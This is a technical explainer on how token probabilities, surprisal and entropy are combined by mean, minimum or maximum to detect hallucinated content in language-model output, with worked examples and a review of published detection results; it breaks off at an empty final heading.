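# Minimum, maximum and mean aggregation of token-level uncertainty

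## Token probability, surprisal and entropy

A large language model generates text in small units called tokens and computes a probability for each one. These probabilities can therefore serve as a warning signal with little extra computation. Researchers look for places where the probability was low and check whether the text there is wrong. They mostly look for hallucination, meaning generated content that is false or that the given source does not support.

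A language model gives one probability for each token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Aggregation combines these probabilities into the single number a reader wants for a sentence or the whole answer. The simplest rules average over all the tokens or keep only the least probable one, and they can give very different results for the same sentence.

### What the model computes at each step

A tokeniser, a fixed program that sits in front of the model, cuts text into tokens from a closed list, the vocabulary. Given the prompt and everything written so far, the model computes a raw score (a logit) $\ell_{t,v}$ for every token $v$ in the vocabulary $\mathcal{V}$ at position $t$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

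$$p_t(v) = \frac{\exp(\ell_{t,v})}{\sum_{u \in \mathcal{V}} \exp(\ell_{t,u})}$$

A decoding rule then picks one token, the software appends it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. The token probability $p_t$ is the value of $p_t(v)$ for the token the rule picked.

The decoding rule affects which tokens appear in the output. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at every step. Random sampling draws from the distribution, so a token with probability 0.04 is chosen about one time in 25, even when another token is much more probable. Dividing the logits by a temperature before the softmax makes sampling more random when the temperature is high and more predictable when it is low. Beam search keeps several partial texts, extends each by every possible token and retains the highest-scoring few.

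Whatever the rule, the probability of a whole text $y$ given an input $x$ is the product of its token probabilities. Xiao and Wang (2021), in *On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation*, write it as

$$p(y \mid x) = p(y_1 \mid x)\prod_{i=2}^{k} p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

This raw product is a poor measure of reliability because it shrinks with every token added. Fifty tokens with probability 0.9 each give a product of about 0.005, while five give about 0.59, although the model assigned every token the same probability.

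### Surprisal and entropy

Surprisal is the negative natural logarithm of the token probability:

$$s_t = -\ln p_t$$

A token with probability 1 has surprisal 0. At 0.9 the surprisal is 0.105, at 0.5 it is 0.69, at 0.04 it is 3.22 and at 0.001 it is 6.91. The logarithm turns the product above into a sum, which makes averaging natural. Programming interfaces usually report the logarithm, called the "logprob", and surprisal is its negative. Some papers use base 2, which multiplies every surprisal by the same constant and doesn't change how sentences rank.

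Token entropy looks at the whole distribution at one position, including all the tokens that the model could have written and did not:

$$H_t = -\sum_{v \in \mathcal{V}} p_t(v)\ln p_t(v)$$

The entropy $H_t$ of the next-token distribution is the average surprisal of a token drawn at random from it. If one token holds all the probability, the entropy is 0. If the probability is spread evenly over $n$ tokens, the entropy is $\ln n$, so $e^{H_t}$ can be read as an effective number of candidates. In image captions that Xiao and Wang chose as illustrations, the entropy at the word "motorcycle" was 0.58 for a motorcycle in a parking lot and 4.80 for one covered in vines. With natural logarithms, these values correspond to about two and about 120 equally likely words.

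Surprisal and entropy can differ widely at the same position. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), which applies the same scores to a model that outputs robot actions as tokens, briefly notes that log-likelihood scores depend on the sampled tokens, while entropy scores depend on the full distribution. In a made-up example, a model gives 0.9 to one year, 0.04 to a second and 0.01 to each of six others. If random sampling picks the second year, its surprisal is 3.22, but the entropy is only 0.50 because the model strongly favours the first year.

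Under greedy decoding, the entropy at a position is at least as large as the surprisal of the chosen token. Greedy decoding always chooses the candidate with the lowest surprisal, and entropy is the average surprisal over all candidates, weighted by probability, so it cannot be lower than the lowest one. If the chosen token has a probability of 0.04, at least 25 candidates share the probability, since none can exceed 0.04.

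High entropy can also be harmless. Xiao and Wang split the entropy sum into a part from suitable tokens and a part from tokens that would be false in that context, and only the second part is directly linked to hallucination. If the probability is spread evenly over 25 birth years, one of them correct, the entropy is 3.22 and a random draw gives a false year 96% of the time. If it is spread evenly over 25 adjectives, all of them suitable, the entropy is the same but there is no risk of a false statement. Low surprisal does not guarantee a correct token either, since a model can assign a probability of 0.9 to a wrong year.

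### From many numbers to one

In an invented example, the sentence "The painter Duval was born in Lyon in 1874." has ten tokens if each word and the full stop count as one, though a real tokeniser might well split the surname or the year. Eight tokens have probability 0.9, "Lyon" has 0.6 and "1874" has 0.04.

The eight confident tokens contribute 0.843 to the total surprisal, "Lyon" contributes 0.511 and the year 3.219. The total is 4.573. Dividing by ten gives the mean surprisal,

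$$\bar{s} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_t = 0.457$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens. Its exponential is the perplexity, $e^{0.457} = 1.58$, which one can read as the model having had, on average, 1.58 equally likely options per token. The other obvious summary is the minimum token probability, 0.04, and since surprisal rises as probability falls, the same token also has the maximum surprisal, 3.22. Now let the model be sure of the year and give it 0.9 like the others:

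| Summary of the invented sentence | Year at 0.04 | Year at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean surprisal | 0.457 | 0.146 |
| Perplexity | 1.58 | 1.16 |
| Minimum token probability | 0.04 | 0.6 |
| Maximum surprisal | 3.22 | 0.51 |

The mean roughly triples, to 0.457. But ten tokens with probability 0.63 each would give about the same mean, so it does not distinguish mild doubt throughout a sentence from the single weak spot in the Duval sentence. The minimum would be the same whether one token or all ten had probability 0.04. Length also affects both measures, because additional confident tokens weaken a local signal in the mean (dilution) and a longer text is more likely to contain a low value that sets the minimum.

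Entropy can be aggregated in the same two ways, by averaging it over all ten positions or keeping the highest value. If the model splits its probability evenly over 25 years, the entropy at the year is $\ln 25 = 3.22$, equal to the surprisal of whichever year it writes. The mean and maximum of surprisal and of entropy give four standard scores. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) used all four to judge sentences written by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, and later papers used them as baselines.

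Measures with similar names can have opposite meanings. *HD-NDEs* (2025) uses "MaxProb" for the largest surprisal in a sentence, so a high value indicates uncertainty. *Detecting Hallucinations in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Attention Patterns and Semantic Alignment* (2025) uses "Maximum Token Probability" for the highest probability anywhere in the response, so a high value indicates confidence in at least one token. For the Duval sentence, the maximum surprisal is 3.22 and the maximum probability is 0.9. The maximum probability would still be 0.9 if the year were even less likely.

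Aggregation is also optional. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) keeps a separate risk score for every token and marks those above a threshold, which is useful for highlighting doubtful words. *The First Token Knows* (2026) uses only the first content-bearing token of the answer, skipping spaces, punctuation and prefixes such as "Answer:". This presumably works best when the answer is short enough for its first token to determine most of it.

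### Access to the probabilities

All of these are grey-box methods, which need the model's output probabilities but not its internal states. These probabilities are not always available. OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6* says to remove requests for log probabilities unless reasoning is switched off, and GPT-6 Astra does not allow reasoning to be switched off. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility (beta)* lists such requests as ignored.

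Entropy requires more information than surprisal because it depends on the probability of every candidate token. According to OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion*, that interface returns at most the 20 most likely tokens per position. Manakul and colleagues had only five from GPT-3, which they suspected was too few. In the example of the 25 equally likely years, keeping only five and rescaling their probabilities to add up to one lowers the entropy from 3.22 to 1.61, the same value as for a model with just five equally likely years to choose from. Keeping 20 years gives 3.00, which is much closer to the full value.

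*The First Token Knows* takes the top 100 candidates, rescales their probabilities, divides the entropy by $\ln 100$ and subtracts the result from 1, so that 1 means certainty and 0 a flat distribution. The 25 years would score 0.30. Such choices make entropy values from different papers hard to compare directly. The formula in Manakul and colleagues' appendix raises 2 to the power of the entropy in bits, which gives the effective number of candidates, 25 for the 25 years. Exponentiating leaves the ranking by highest entropy unchanged, but it can change the ranking by average entropy because it gives very uncertain positions more weight.

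### How researchers grade a score

To test a score, researchers collect sentences that people have labelled right or wrong and check whether the wrong ones get higher risk scores. A user would set a threshold and flag every sentence that scores above it, but any single threshold is arbitrary, so papers mostly report measures that cover all thresholds.

The first is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of incorrect sentences flagged against the share of correct sentences flagged, as the threshold moves from strict to lax. The area equals the probability that the detector ranks a random incorrect sentence as riskier than a random correct one. Random guessing gives 50% regardless of the proportion of incorrect sentences, and a perfect ranking gives 100%.

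AUC-PR is the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged sentences that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong sentences that the detector flags. *Resolving power* (2023) interprets the area as the average precision over all levels of recall. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) explains that random guessing gives an AUC-PR equal to the share of positives in the data, which is 0.5 for an even split and 0.09 when there is one positive for every ten negatives.

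How good an AUC-PR score is in hallucination detection depends on how common the target sentences are. Of the 1,908 GPT-3 sentences that Manakul and colleagues had people label, 73% contained something false. Random guessing therefore gets an AUC-PR of 72.96 at finding the false sentences and 27.04 at finding the true ones. A score of 80 would beat guessing by about 7 points in the first task and 53 in the second.

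Two corrections to a ranking can raise AUROC equally but average precision by different amounts. Suppose a detector ranks five sentences from riskiest to safest as right, wrong, right, wrong, right. It orders three of the six possible pairs of one wrong and one right sentence correctly, so its AUROC is 50%. Its average precision is also 50%. Swapping the top two sentences raises AUROC to 67%, and so does swapping the third and fourth instead. Average precision rises to 75% with the first swap but only to 58% with the second.

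McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, prove the general version: correcting any one such misordered neighbouring pair improves AUROC by the same amount, but improves AUC-PR more the higher the pair is ranked. They use this result to argue that the choice between the two measures should depend on what the detector is for, and they reject the common advice to prefer AUC-PR whenever positives are rare. Saito and Rehmsmeier had recommended precision-recall plots for imbalanced data because a ROC plot can make a detector look good even when many of its flags are wrong.

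I think their point carries over to hallucination.

Whether to prefer AUC-PR depends on how the scores will be used. A team with time to check only the few highest-scored sentences has reason to prefer it. A team most concerned about missing errors has less reason to, because missed errors sit low in the ranking, where fixing a ranking mistake raises AUC-PR the least.

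## Averaging surprisal or entropy over the whole text

The mean surprisal, 0.457 for the Duval sentence, measures how improbable a text was per token. The geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is the $T$-th root of their product, carries the same information:

$$\left(\prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t\right)^{1/T} = e^{-\bar{s}} = \frac{1}{\text{perplexity}}$$

In the Duval sentence this is 0.633. As the mean surprisal rises, the perplexity rises and the geometric mean falls. All three therefore rank any set of texts in the same order of risk, and their AUROC and AUC-PR are identical because those metrics depend only on the order. Perplexity and average log-probability from the same model are thus the same detector, even if a paper lists them as two.

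Translation researchers usually drop the minus sign from mean surprisal and call the result Seq-Logprob, for sequence log-probability. The usual reason for dividing by length, given in *Contextualized Sequence Likelihood* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2024), is that longer answers otherwise tend to get lower confidence.

The arithmetic mean of the probabilities can rank two texts in the opposite order from the geometric mean. Suppose one text has nine tokens at 0.9 and one at 0.001, and another has ten tokens at 0.7. The first has the higher arithmetic mean, 0.81 to 0.70, but the lower geometric mean, 0.46 to 0.70. A single token can lower the arithmetic mean by at most $1/T$, so the arithmetic mean hardly separates an unlikely token from a nearly impossible one, whereas surprisal has no upper limit. If the probability of the year in the Duval sentence fell from 0.04 to 0.0004, the arithmetic mean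 would drop only from 0.784 to 0.780, while the mean surprisal would double from 0.457 to 0.918.

The mean entropy, also called the entropy production rate, measures how uncertain the model was, on average, about each next token. If the software samples directly from the model's distribution, the mean entropy and mean surprisal tend to be close over a long text. Under greedy decoding, the mean entropy is always at least as large as the mean surprisal.

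### How one bad token gets diluted

Take a text of $T$ tokens in which one token has surprisal $s^{*}$ where a confident token would have had $s_0$, and leave everything else alone. The other $T-1$ terms cancel, and the two averages differ by

$$\bar{s}_{\text{bad}} - \bar{s}_{\text{good}} = \frac{s^{*} - s_0}{T}$$

The bad token raises the mean by its excess surprisal divided by the number of tokens in the text. In the Duval sentence, the year has probability 0.04 and surprisal 3.219. At probability 0.9 its surprisal would be 0.105, so the excess is 3.114. This adds 0.311 to the mean over ten tokens, but only 0.016 over a 200-token passage, the same increase as if the probability of all 200 tokens fell from 0.900 to 0.886.

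Whether a rise of 0.016 is visible depends on how much correct texts differ from each other anyway. As a rough model, let the surprisals in correct text have standard deviation $\sigma$ and be independent of one another. The average over $T$ tokens then has standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{T}$. An error that adds an excess $d$ to each of $k$ tokens moves the average by $kd/T$, and in units of the ordinary variation this is

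$$\frac{kd/T}{\sigma/\sqrt{T}} = \frac{kd}{\sigma\sqrt{T}}$$

With $\sigma = 1$, the doubtful year raises the average by 0.98 times its standard deviation in a ten-token text and by 0.22 times in a 200-token text. The average is less noisy in longer texts, but the effect of a single error shrinks faster than the noise.

The result reverses when the error covers the whole text, because then $k = T$ and the ratio becomes $d\sqrt{T}/\sigma$, which grows with length. An excess of only 0.3 on every token raises the average by 0.95 standard deviations in a text of ten tokens and by 4.2 in one of 200. In a long answer, the average therefore detects slightly raised uncertainty throughout much better than a single wrong word. Real surprisals are not independent, because a difficult topic or an odd style raises the surprisal of many tokens at once. The variation between texts therefore shrinks more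 slowly than $1/\sqrt{T}$, which makes a local error even harder to detect than the formula suggests.

### How long real errors are

In *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) collected 17,790 responses in which six models answered questions, summarized news or described businesses from supplied documents. Two annotators independently marked the spans of each response that the documents contradicted or did not support. The responses averaged 131 words, and 43.1% contained at least one such span. The annotators agreed 91.8% of the time on whole responses and 78.8% on spans, so the exact boundaries are less reliable than the response-level labels.

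Itkin (2026), in *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection*, turned these marks into a label for every word and measured the unbroken runs. Half of the 13,277 spans are five tokens long or shorter:

| Length of hallucinated span | Share of spans |
|---|---|
| 1 token | 10.5% |
| 2 to 5 tokens | 40.6% |
| 6 to 20 tokens | 39.8% |
| More than 20 tokens | 9.2% |

The long runs raise the mean to 9.4. Itkin's tokens are whole words, so the spans would be somewhat longer if counted in a language model's own tokens.

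Hallucinated words make up 5.6% of the whole corpus. If responses with an error are about as long as the others, roughly 13% of the words in a flawed response are hallucinated, and the other 87% go into the average as ordinary text. In a 131-word response, a five-word hallucinated span adds 0.12 to the mean if every word has the same excess as the doubtful year, but only 0.024 if just one word does. Spans of more than 20 words could add about 0.5, which might well be detectable in the average, but fewer than one in ten spans are that long.

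Even a fairly long span may contain few surprising words. In an example from Niu and colleagues, the source passage says the best time for ultrasound pictures is between 24 and 30 weeks of pregnancy, but the response says 20 to 32. The annotators marked eleven words, of which only the two numbers are wrong. Both numbers appear elsewhere in the passage as the range for a good 3D scan, so a model that copies them from there could easily be confident.

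The annotators also marked true statements that the documents don't support, and there is no particular reason for a model to give those a low probability. The six models date from 2023, so newer ones may well produce a different mix.

### When the whole output has gone wrong

Translation systems occasionally produce a fluent sentence unrelated to the source. *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (Guerreiro, Voita and Martins, 2022) gives the example of a German sentence about moving into the rooms, opening the windows and admiring the view, which was translated as "The staff were very friendly and helpful." The error spans the whole sentence rather than a single token. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins hypothesized that the model's uncertainty is high throughout such a translation. If so, averaging over all the tokens is a sensible way to detect it.

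They trained a German–English system of about 77 million parameters, tiny by present standards, and had it translate 1.3 million sentences not seen in training. Several detectors then ranked the translations. From each ranking they took the 250 worst cases and another 250 drawn from roughly the worst 0.4% (about 5,000 translations). Professional translators labelled the 3,415 translations that remained after duplicates were removed. They judged 2,048 correct, 1,073 to contain ordinary translation errors, and 294 to be hallucinations. Of the hallucinations, 118 were fully detached from the source, 90 were strongly detached, and 86 were "oscillatory", meaning that words or phrases repeat for no reason.

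Average log-probability caught more hallucinations than any other detector that doesn't use a human reference translation. It did about as well as COMET, a trained quality metric that uses the reference. The version of COMET without a reference found fewer than half as many hallucinations as the simple uncertainty scores. However, in a random sample of 200 translations flagged by average log-probability, 33% were correct. Guerreiro et al. then had the system produce ten alternatives for each of these sentences and kept the one with the best automatic score. The share of correct translations rose to 85%, the number of hallucinations fell to a third of what it had been, and almost all the translations that had been correct stayed correct.

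A follow-up paper, *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation* (Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues, 2022), uses the same labelled translations and gives figures for the average by type of hallucination. The last column is the share of other translations that a user would wrongly flag with a threshold loose enough to catch 90% of the hallucinations.

| Type of hallucination | Cases | AUROC | Wrongly flagged at 90% caught |
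|---|---|---|---|
| Fully detached | 118 | 95.64 | 4.62% |
| Strongly detached | 90 | 80.15 | 65.39% |
| Oscillatory | 86 | 71.10 | 72.99% |
| All | 294 | 83.40 | 59.02% |

For the detached cases, the gradient is what dilution would produce. A strongly detached translation still renders part of the source, and presumably the model writes that part with ordinary confidence. The translators agreed least on strong detachment, however, so some of those labels may be wrong. The weak result on repetition probably has a different cause. Once a phrase has appeared twice, a third appearance is easy to predict, so each confident repeat lowers the mean surprisal.

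The way the translations were selected biases these figures in opposite directions. Every translation in the pool had ranked badly with at least one detector, so the correct ones look more suspicious than usual and the false-alarm rates are higher than they would be on ordinary translations. The translators never saw hallucinations that no detector ranked badly, so the total number the average missed is unknown.

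Other detectors soon outperformed the average on that dataset. Guerreiro and colleagues built one that measures how far the model's attention to the source words departs from its usual pattern, and it reached an AUROC of 87.17. LaBSE, a separate model that compares the meaning of sentences across languages, reached 91.72. *HalOmi* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2023) then tested the detectors on 18 translation directions with a larger multilingual system. The attention-based method performed close to chance, and average log-probability was the most stable across directions. Earlier claims to have beaten it were based on a single language pair. One trained quality estimator, BLASER 2.0-QE, did about as well as the best methods on widely used languages and better on rarely translated ones.

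Dale and colleagues tested hallucination detectors on whole sentences and on individual words. Average log-probability was better at detecting hallucinations in whole sentences than a measure of how much each translated word draws on the source, but the source measure was better than log-probability at picking out the hallucinated words. At least in that system, token probabilities were more useful for judging a whole translation than for locating the words at fault.

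How far does this transfer to a chatbot that gets a birth year wrong? Not very far, I'd expect from the definitions alone.

Guerreiro and colleagues did not count a mistranslated name or date as a hallucination, because such an error is a failed attempt to translate the source rather than a departure from it. Their best heuristic for detecting errors in names was a model trained to spot individual replaced tokens.

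### What else moves the average

A high average can come from text that is merely unusual. Dale and colleagues show a one-word input, "Kemet.", which the system correctly copied into Spanish. The detector flagged it because its mean surprisal was 2.76 (an average log-probability of −2.76). In such a short text, there are no other words to offset a rare one. Three real hallucinations in the same set of examples had mean surprisals of 2.18, 2.40 and 2.58, so any threshold that flags them also flags "Kemet." Averaging can also hide errors in longer text. In a sentence about the politician Newt Gingrich, the system added two words that were not in the English, but the mean surprisal was only 0.39 and the detector did not flag it.

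Topic has a similar effect over a longer stretch of text. If a correct 200-token biography contains ten unusual surnames, each with a surprisal 2 units above that of a common word, the surnames add 0.10 to the mean. That is more than six times what the doubtful year adds in a passage of that length. Mean surprisal would rank the accurate biography of an obscure family as more uncertain than a biography of a famous family that contains a false date.

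Lin and colleagues point out that an answer's probability depends on both how likely its claim is and how likely its phrasing is, so a correct answer can get a low score if it is phrased awkwardly. They also give the example of a question about what Neil Armstrong did on July 20, 1969. A reply may repeat the date and mention Buzz Aldrin. These details have little to do with whether the reply is right, but the average gives their tokens as much weight as those in "landed on the Moon".

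Padding of this kind can also mask uncertainty. If the six tokens that answer a question have a mean surprisal of 0.5, and the model first repeats ten tokens of the question at 0.1 each, the mean falls from 0.5 to 0.25 even though the answer is just as uncertain. The plain average gives each token a weight of $1/T$. Lin et al. instead take the weights from the model's attention to its own answer.

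Style becomes a larger problem when the probabilities come from a proxy model, a second model that scores text it did not write. Itkin used TinyLlama, a small open model, as the proxy and compared hallucinated with faithful text written for the same query. TinyLlama's entropy was 0.295 higher on the hallucinated text when different models had written the two texts, but only 0.090 higher when the same model had written both. About two thirds of the apparent signal seems to have come from differences in how the models write. Tested on single words rather than averages, TinyLlama's log-probability had an AUROC of 54.9%, barely above guessing.

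Setting the threshold by domain can solve part of this problem. Guerreiro and colleagues recommend a low percentile of the scores for clean text from the domain where the detector will run, and they got very similar thresholds from 10,000 examples and from the full 1.3 million. A threshold set on legal contracts then accounts for the vocabulary of contracts. It doesn't help distinguish a correct but oddly phrased answer from a fluent one in the same domain that gives the wrong year.

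## Why one surprising token can signal a fabricated name or number

A wrong year in a long, fluent answer takes up only a token or two, so it has little effect on the average uncertainty. Those tokens can still be more uncertain than the rest, because predicting a name, date or figure requires information that predicting the surrounding words doesn't.

### Where the surprise comes from

In the sentence "The painter Duval was born in Lyon in 1874", the word after "born" is almost certainly "in" or "on". A model can predict this from grammar and the conventions of biography, which it can learn from texts that never mention Duval. It can also predict from these that a date follows the second "in", but choosing the right year requires a fact about Duval.

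If the model learned the correct year in training, that year gets most of the probability and its surprisal is low. If it did not, the context still narrows the range, say to the 25 years from 1860 to 1884, but each year gets the same probability, 0.04. Because the model lacks the fact, whichever year the decoding rule picks is both surprising and very likely wrong.

Manakul and colleagues illustrate this with two unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", the model may give "footballer" a high probability and "carpenter" a very low one, because Messi probably appears many times in the training data. After "John Smith is a", the distribution may be flat, and the word the model generates is then likely to be false. This is a thought experiment, and John Smith is a slightly awkward choice because many people have that name. Even a model that had learned about all of them would spread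 its probability over many occupations, so a flat distribution can come from an ambiguous prompt as well as from a gap in knowledge.

### Why the rest of the name looks normal

Tokenisers often split a surname into pieces, and usually only some of the pieces are surprising. Suppose the next sentence has to name Duval's teacher, but the model has not learned who it was and gives 50 surnames equal probability. One of them is "Lemonnier", split into "Lem", "onn" and "ier". The first piece has a probability of 0.02 and a surprisal of 3.91. No other candidate starts with "Lem", so the other two pieces have a probability close to 1, even though the whole name is a guess. The mean surprisal over the three pieces is only 1.30.

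The surprisals of the pieces always add up to the surprisal of the whole name or number, but the split between them depends on where the tokeniser cuts. All 25 candidate years begin with "18", so if the tokeniser cuts "1874" into "18" and "74", the "74" carries the full surprisal of 3.22. If it cuts the year into "187" and "4", the "187" has a probability of 0.4, because ten of the 25 years are in the 1870s, and a surprisal of 0.92. The "4" then has a probability of 0.1 and a surprisal of 2.30. The maximum has dropped by almost a third, with no change in what the model has learned.

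The most surprising token is the last one in both versions, but it was the first in the surname. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example, "born in 2002", where perhaps only the final token, "02", is wrong.

A fabrication can also make later falsehoods easy to predict. If the text has falsely called John Smith a carpenter, the tokens in a later sentence about furniture he made may all have high probability. A surprising token is therefore a better sign of where a fabrication starts than of how far it extends.

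### Harmless and harmful entropy

With $\mathcal{F}_t$ for the set of tokens that would be false at position $t$, the split of the entropy by Xiao and Wang is

$$H_t = -\sum_{v \notin \mathcal{F}_t} p_t(v)\ln p_t(v) \;-\; \sum_{v \in \mathcal{F}_t} p_t(v)\ln p_t(v)$$

Under random sampling, the chance of writing something false is the total probability of the false tokens:

$$R_t = \sum_{v \in \mathcal{F}_t} p_t(v)$$

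If $R_t$ is close to zero, the false part of the entropy must be too. Xiao and Wang note that the two don't otherwise have to rise together. For example, if only one token is false and its probability is $p$, it contributes $-p\ln p$ to the entropy, which is 0.046 when $p$ is 0.01 and 0.049 when $p$ is 0.95. These contributions are nearly equal, although the risk of a false statement is 1% in the first case and 95% in the second. The contribution peaks at a probability of about 0.37 and then shrinks, approaching zero as the false token's probability approaches 1.

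Nobody can compute the split for ordinary text, because that would require listing every false continuation at every position. A detector can therefore use only the total. Xiao and Wang tested whether the total rises with the error rate, using systems that were small by present standards.

They trained four image-captioning models and grouped the objects mentioned in the captions by the entropy at the word. In all four, the share of objects that were not in the picture rose with the entropy. They also labelled 400 captions per model by hand for whether the verbs fitted the picture. Between 0% and 3% of the verbs were unsuitable where the entropy was at most 0.8, compared with between 22% and 44% where it was above 4.0. More than half of the verbs were therefore suitable even at the most uncertain positions, as one would expect if much of the entropy came from a choice among suitable words.

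To measure missing knowledge more directly, Xiao and Wang used ensembles of five models with the same design. They measured how much the models disagreed by subtracting the average entropy of the five separate predictions from the entropy of the averaged prediction. If all five models spread their probability evenly over the same 25 adjectives, the difference is zero. If each puts all its probability on a different birth year, the difference is $\ln 5 = 1.61$, even though each model's own entropy is zero. Across the four designs, this disagreement correlated with hallucinated content at 0.27 to 0.36, compared with 0.13 to 0.30 for the average entropy of the separate models. Both correlations are weak, and running an ensemble takes five times as much computation.

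In a second experiment, Xiao and Wang had a model write sentences from Wikipedia tables and compared the 5% with the highest average entropy to the 5% with the lowest. People judged 41.3% of the high-entropy sentences faithful to the table, compared with 99.0% of the low-entropy ones. But only 46% of the high-entropy sentences were fluent, while all of the low-entropy ones were. The high average seems to have picked out sentences that had gone wrong in general, rather than good sentences with one invented figure.

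Penalising uncertainty while the model writes gives a more direct test. For one captioning model, the strongest penalty on disagreement reduced the share of hallucinated objects from 5.5% to 3.6%. The captions also mentioned about 11% fewer objects, so the model partly avoided errors by leaving things out. In the table task, a mild penalty raised faithfulness from 79% to 84% but lowered fluency from 92% to 83%. With a stronger penalty, faithfulness was only 80% and fluency fell to 73%.

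### The first token of a short answer

Short factual questions are a cleaner test of the knowledge-gap account, because nearly every token in the answer belongs to the requested name or number. *The First Token Knows* tests how well the entropy at the first content-bearing token separates right answers from wrong ones. Three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered 1,000 factual questions from PopQA and 1,000 from TriviaQA. They answered from memory and were told to use as few words as possible. A larger Qwen model graded their answers against the accepted ones.

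The main competing method in the test was semantic agreement, which samples ten more answers to the same question. A second model groups all the answers by meaning, and the score is the share of samples that mean the same as the original answer. This requires generating about eleven times as much text.

| Average AUROC over three models | PopQA | TriviaQA | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-token entropy | 87.5% | 76.4% | 82.0% |
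| Semantic agreement, ten samples | 83.9% | 74.8% | 79.3% |
| Same first word, ten samples | 80.2% | 70.3% | 75.2% |
| Confidence stated by the model | 70.5% | 69.5% | 70.0% |

First-token entropy did best in five of the six combinations of model and dataset, but its lead over semantic agreement was statistically significant in only three. The paper therefore claims only to match the sampling method. Combining the two scores raised the AUROC by just 2.1 points on average, so they seem to capture largely the same uncertainty.

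The third row of the table helps to explain this. Counting how many of ten samples start with the same word gives a rough estimate of that word's probability, and the count can take only eleven values, from zero to ten. The software has the exact probabilities before it samples anything, so the ten extra answers mostly provide a noisier version of a number it already had.

The results are better on PopQA, where the models got 24% of questions right, than on TriviaQA, where they got 59%. One possible reason is that most PopQA errors come from facts the models never learned, which is the case this account describes. The paper itself suggests that sampling is relatively more useful on TriviaQA because the answers there are longer and vary more in wording.

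The experiment doesn't show that the first token is special, because it doesn't compare that token's probability with the probability of the whole answer or of its least likely token. Candidate answers can easily share a first token. If a model splits its probability between John Adams and John Quincy Adams, "John" is certain and the uncertainty appears only at the second word. The tests also cover only short answers in English. On TriviaQA, two of the models gave slightly lower confidence to longer answers, even after the analysis controlled for correctness. The judge came from the same family as one of the three models, which may have biased it toward that model's answers.

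### Names and numbers inside longer texts

The results are much weaker for biographies and medical explanations, which mix names and figures with a lot of ordinary prose. In *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025) built a dataset, HalluEntity, from 157 biographies written by ChatGPT. An earlier project had broken these biographies into short facts and checked each against Wikipedia. Yeh and colleagues used GPT-4o to help map the verdicts back onto the text, then corrected the results by hand. In "He was born on March 9, 1941, in Ramos Mejia", the date is right and the place is wrong, so only "Ramos Mejia" is labeled hallucinated.

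The dataset has 18,785 of these labelled units, 15% of them hallucinated. It calls them all entities, although they include words like "he" and "on" and even full stops, which count as correct by default. Errors are more common where the knowledge-gap account predicts. In the dataset, 36.2% of the numbers and 30.9% of the proper nouns were part of a hallucinated unit, but only 11.7% of the prepositions were.

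Yeh and colleagues then ran the biographies through 17 open models, averaged the surprisal or entropy over the tokens of each unit, and checked whether the hallucinated units scored higher. With Meta's Llama 3 8B, both scores had an AUROC of 57%. The AUC-PR was 0.17 for surprisal and 0.18 for entropy, while random guessing would score 0.15. The other models did about as badly, with AUROCs between 54% and 66%, and larger versions of the same model did almost no better.

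At the threshold with the best balance of precision and recall, surprisal found 74% of the hallucinated units, but only 18% of its flags were right. These figures imply that it flagged about 62% of all the units in the biographies, so a reader who checked every flag would have to check most of the text.

Obeso and colleagues got better results from a different design. Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B wrote long answers to prompts that asked for as many names, dates and numbers as possible. Claude Sonnet 4 then picked out the entities and checked them using web search. The researchers scored each entity by its highest token entropy or its highest token perplexity. The highest perplexity ranks entities in the same order as the maximum surprisal.

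| AUROC | 8B, surprisal | 8B, entropy | 70B, surprisal | 70B, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 76.0% | 74.2% | 70.6% | 71.2% |
| LongFact++ (biographies, law, citations and other topics) | 74.7% | 73.0% | 73.1% | 73.9% |
| HealthBench (medical answers) | 65.1% | 66.5% | 64.5% | 64.7% |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 90.2% | 93.8% | 81.2% | 84.2% |

At least three differences could explain why these figures are higher than the 57% on HalluEntity. The probabilities came from the model that wrote the text, the score used the most uncertain token instead of averaging over the entity, and the test left out function words, which can be surprising merely because another wording was possible. The two studies differ in all three ways, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Itkin's result with TinyLlama, which was barely above guessing on single words, suggests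 that the first difference is important.

Even in the better results, surprisal misses most errors at a tolerable rate of false alarms. On LongFact, with a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of correct entities, it caught 36% of the hallucinated ones for the smaller model and 30% for the larger.

The TriviaQA row, at 93.8%, looks much better but is hard to compare with other results. Obeso and colleagues had the model answer each question five times and kept only the questions it got right every time or wrong every time. This removes the questions the model gets right only some of the time, which are presumably the hardest to classify. *The First Token Knows* didn't filter the questions, and the same 8B model reached 79.4% on TriviaQA with first-token entropy. The two uncertainty scores aren't identical, but the filter probably explains much of the gap.

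The labels are also imperfect. In a check with deliberately inserted errors, the labelling process found 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. It also labelled an entity as hallucinated if the search found too little evidence to decide. A true but obscure name could therefore be labelled as hallucinated, and if the model also gave it a low probability, the detector's false alarm would count as a correct detection.

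Some errors can't be traced to a single entity. Obeso and colleagues give the phrase "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946" as an example of a claim that may be false even though the academy is real. If the person was never elected, the error is the link between the person and the academy, and it is not obvious which token should be surprising.

### Correct names that look surprising

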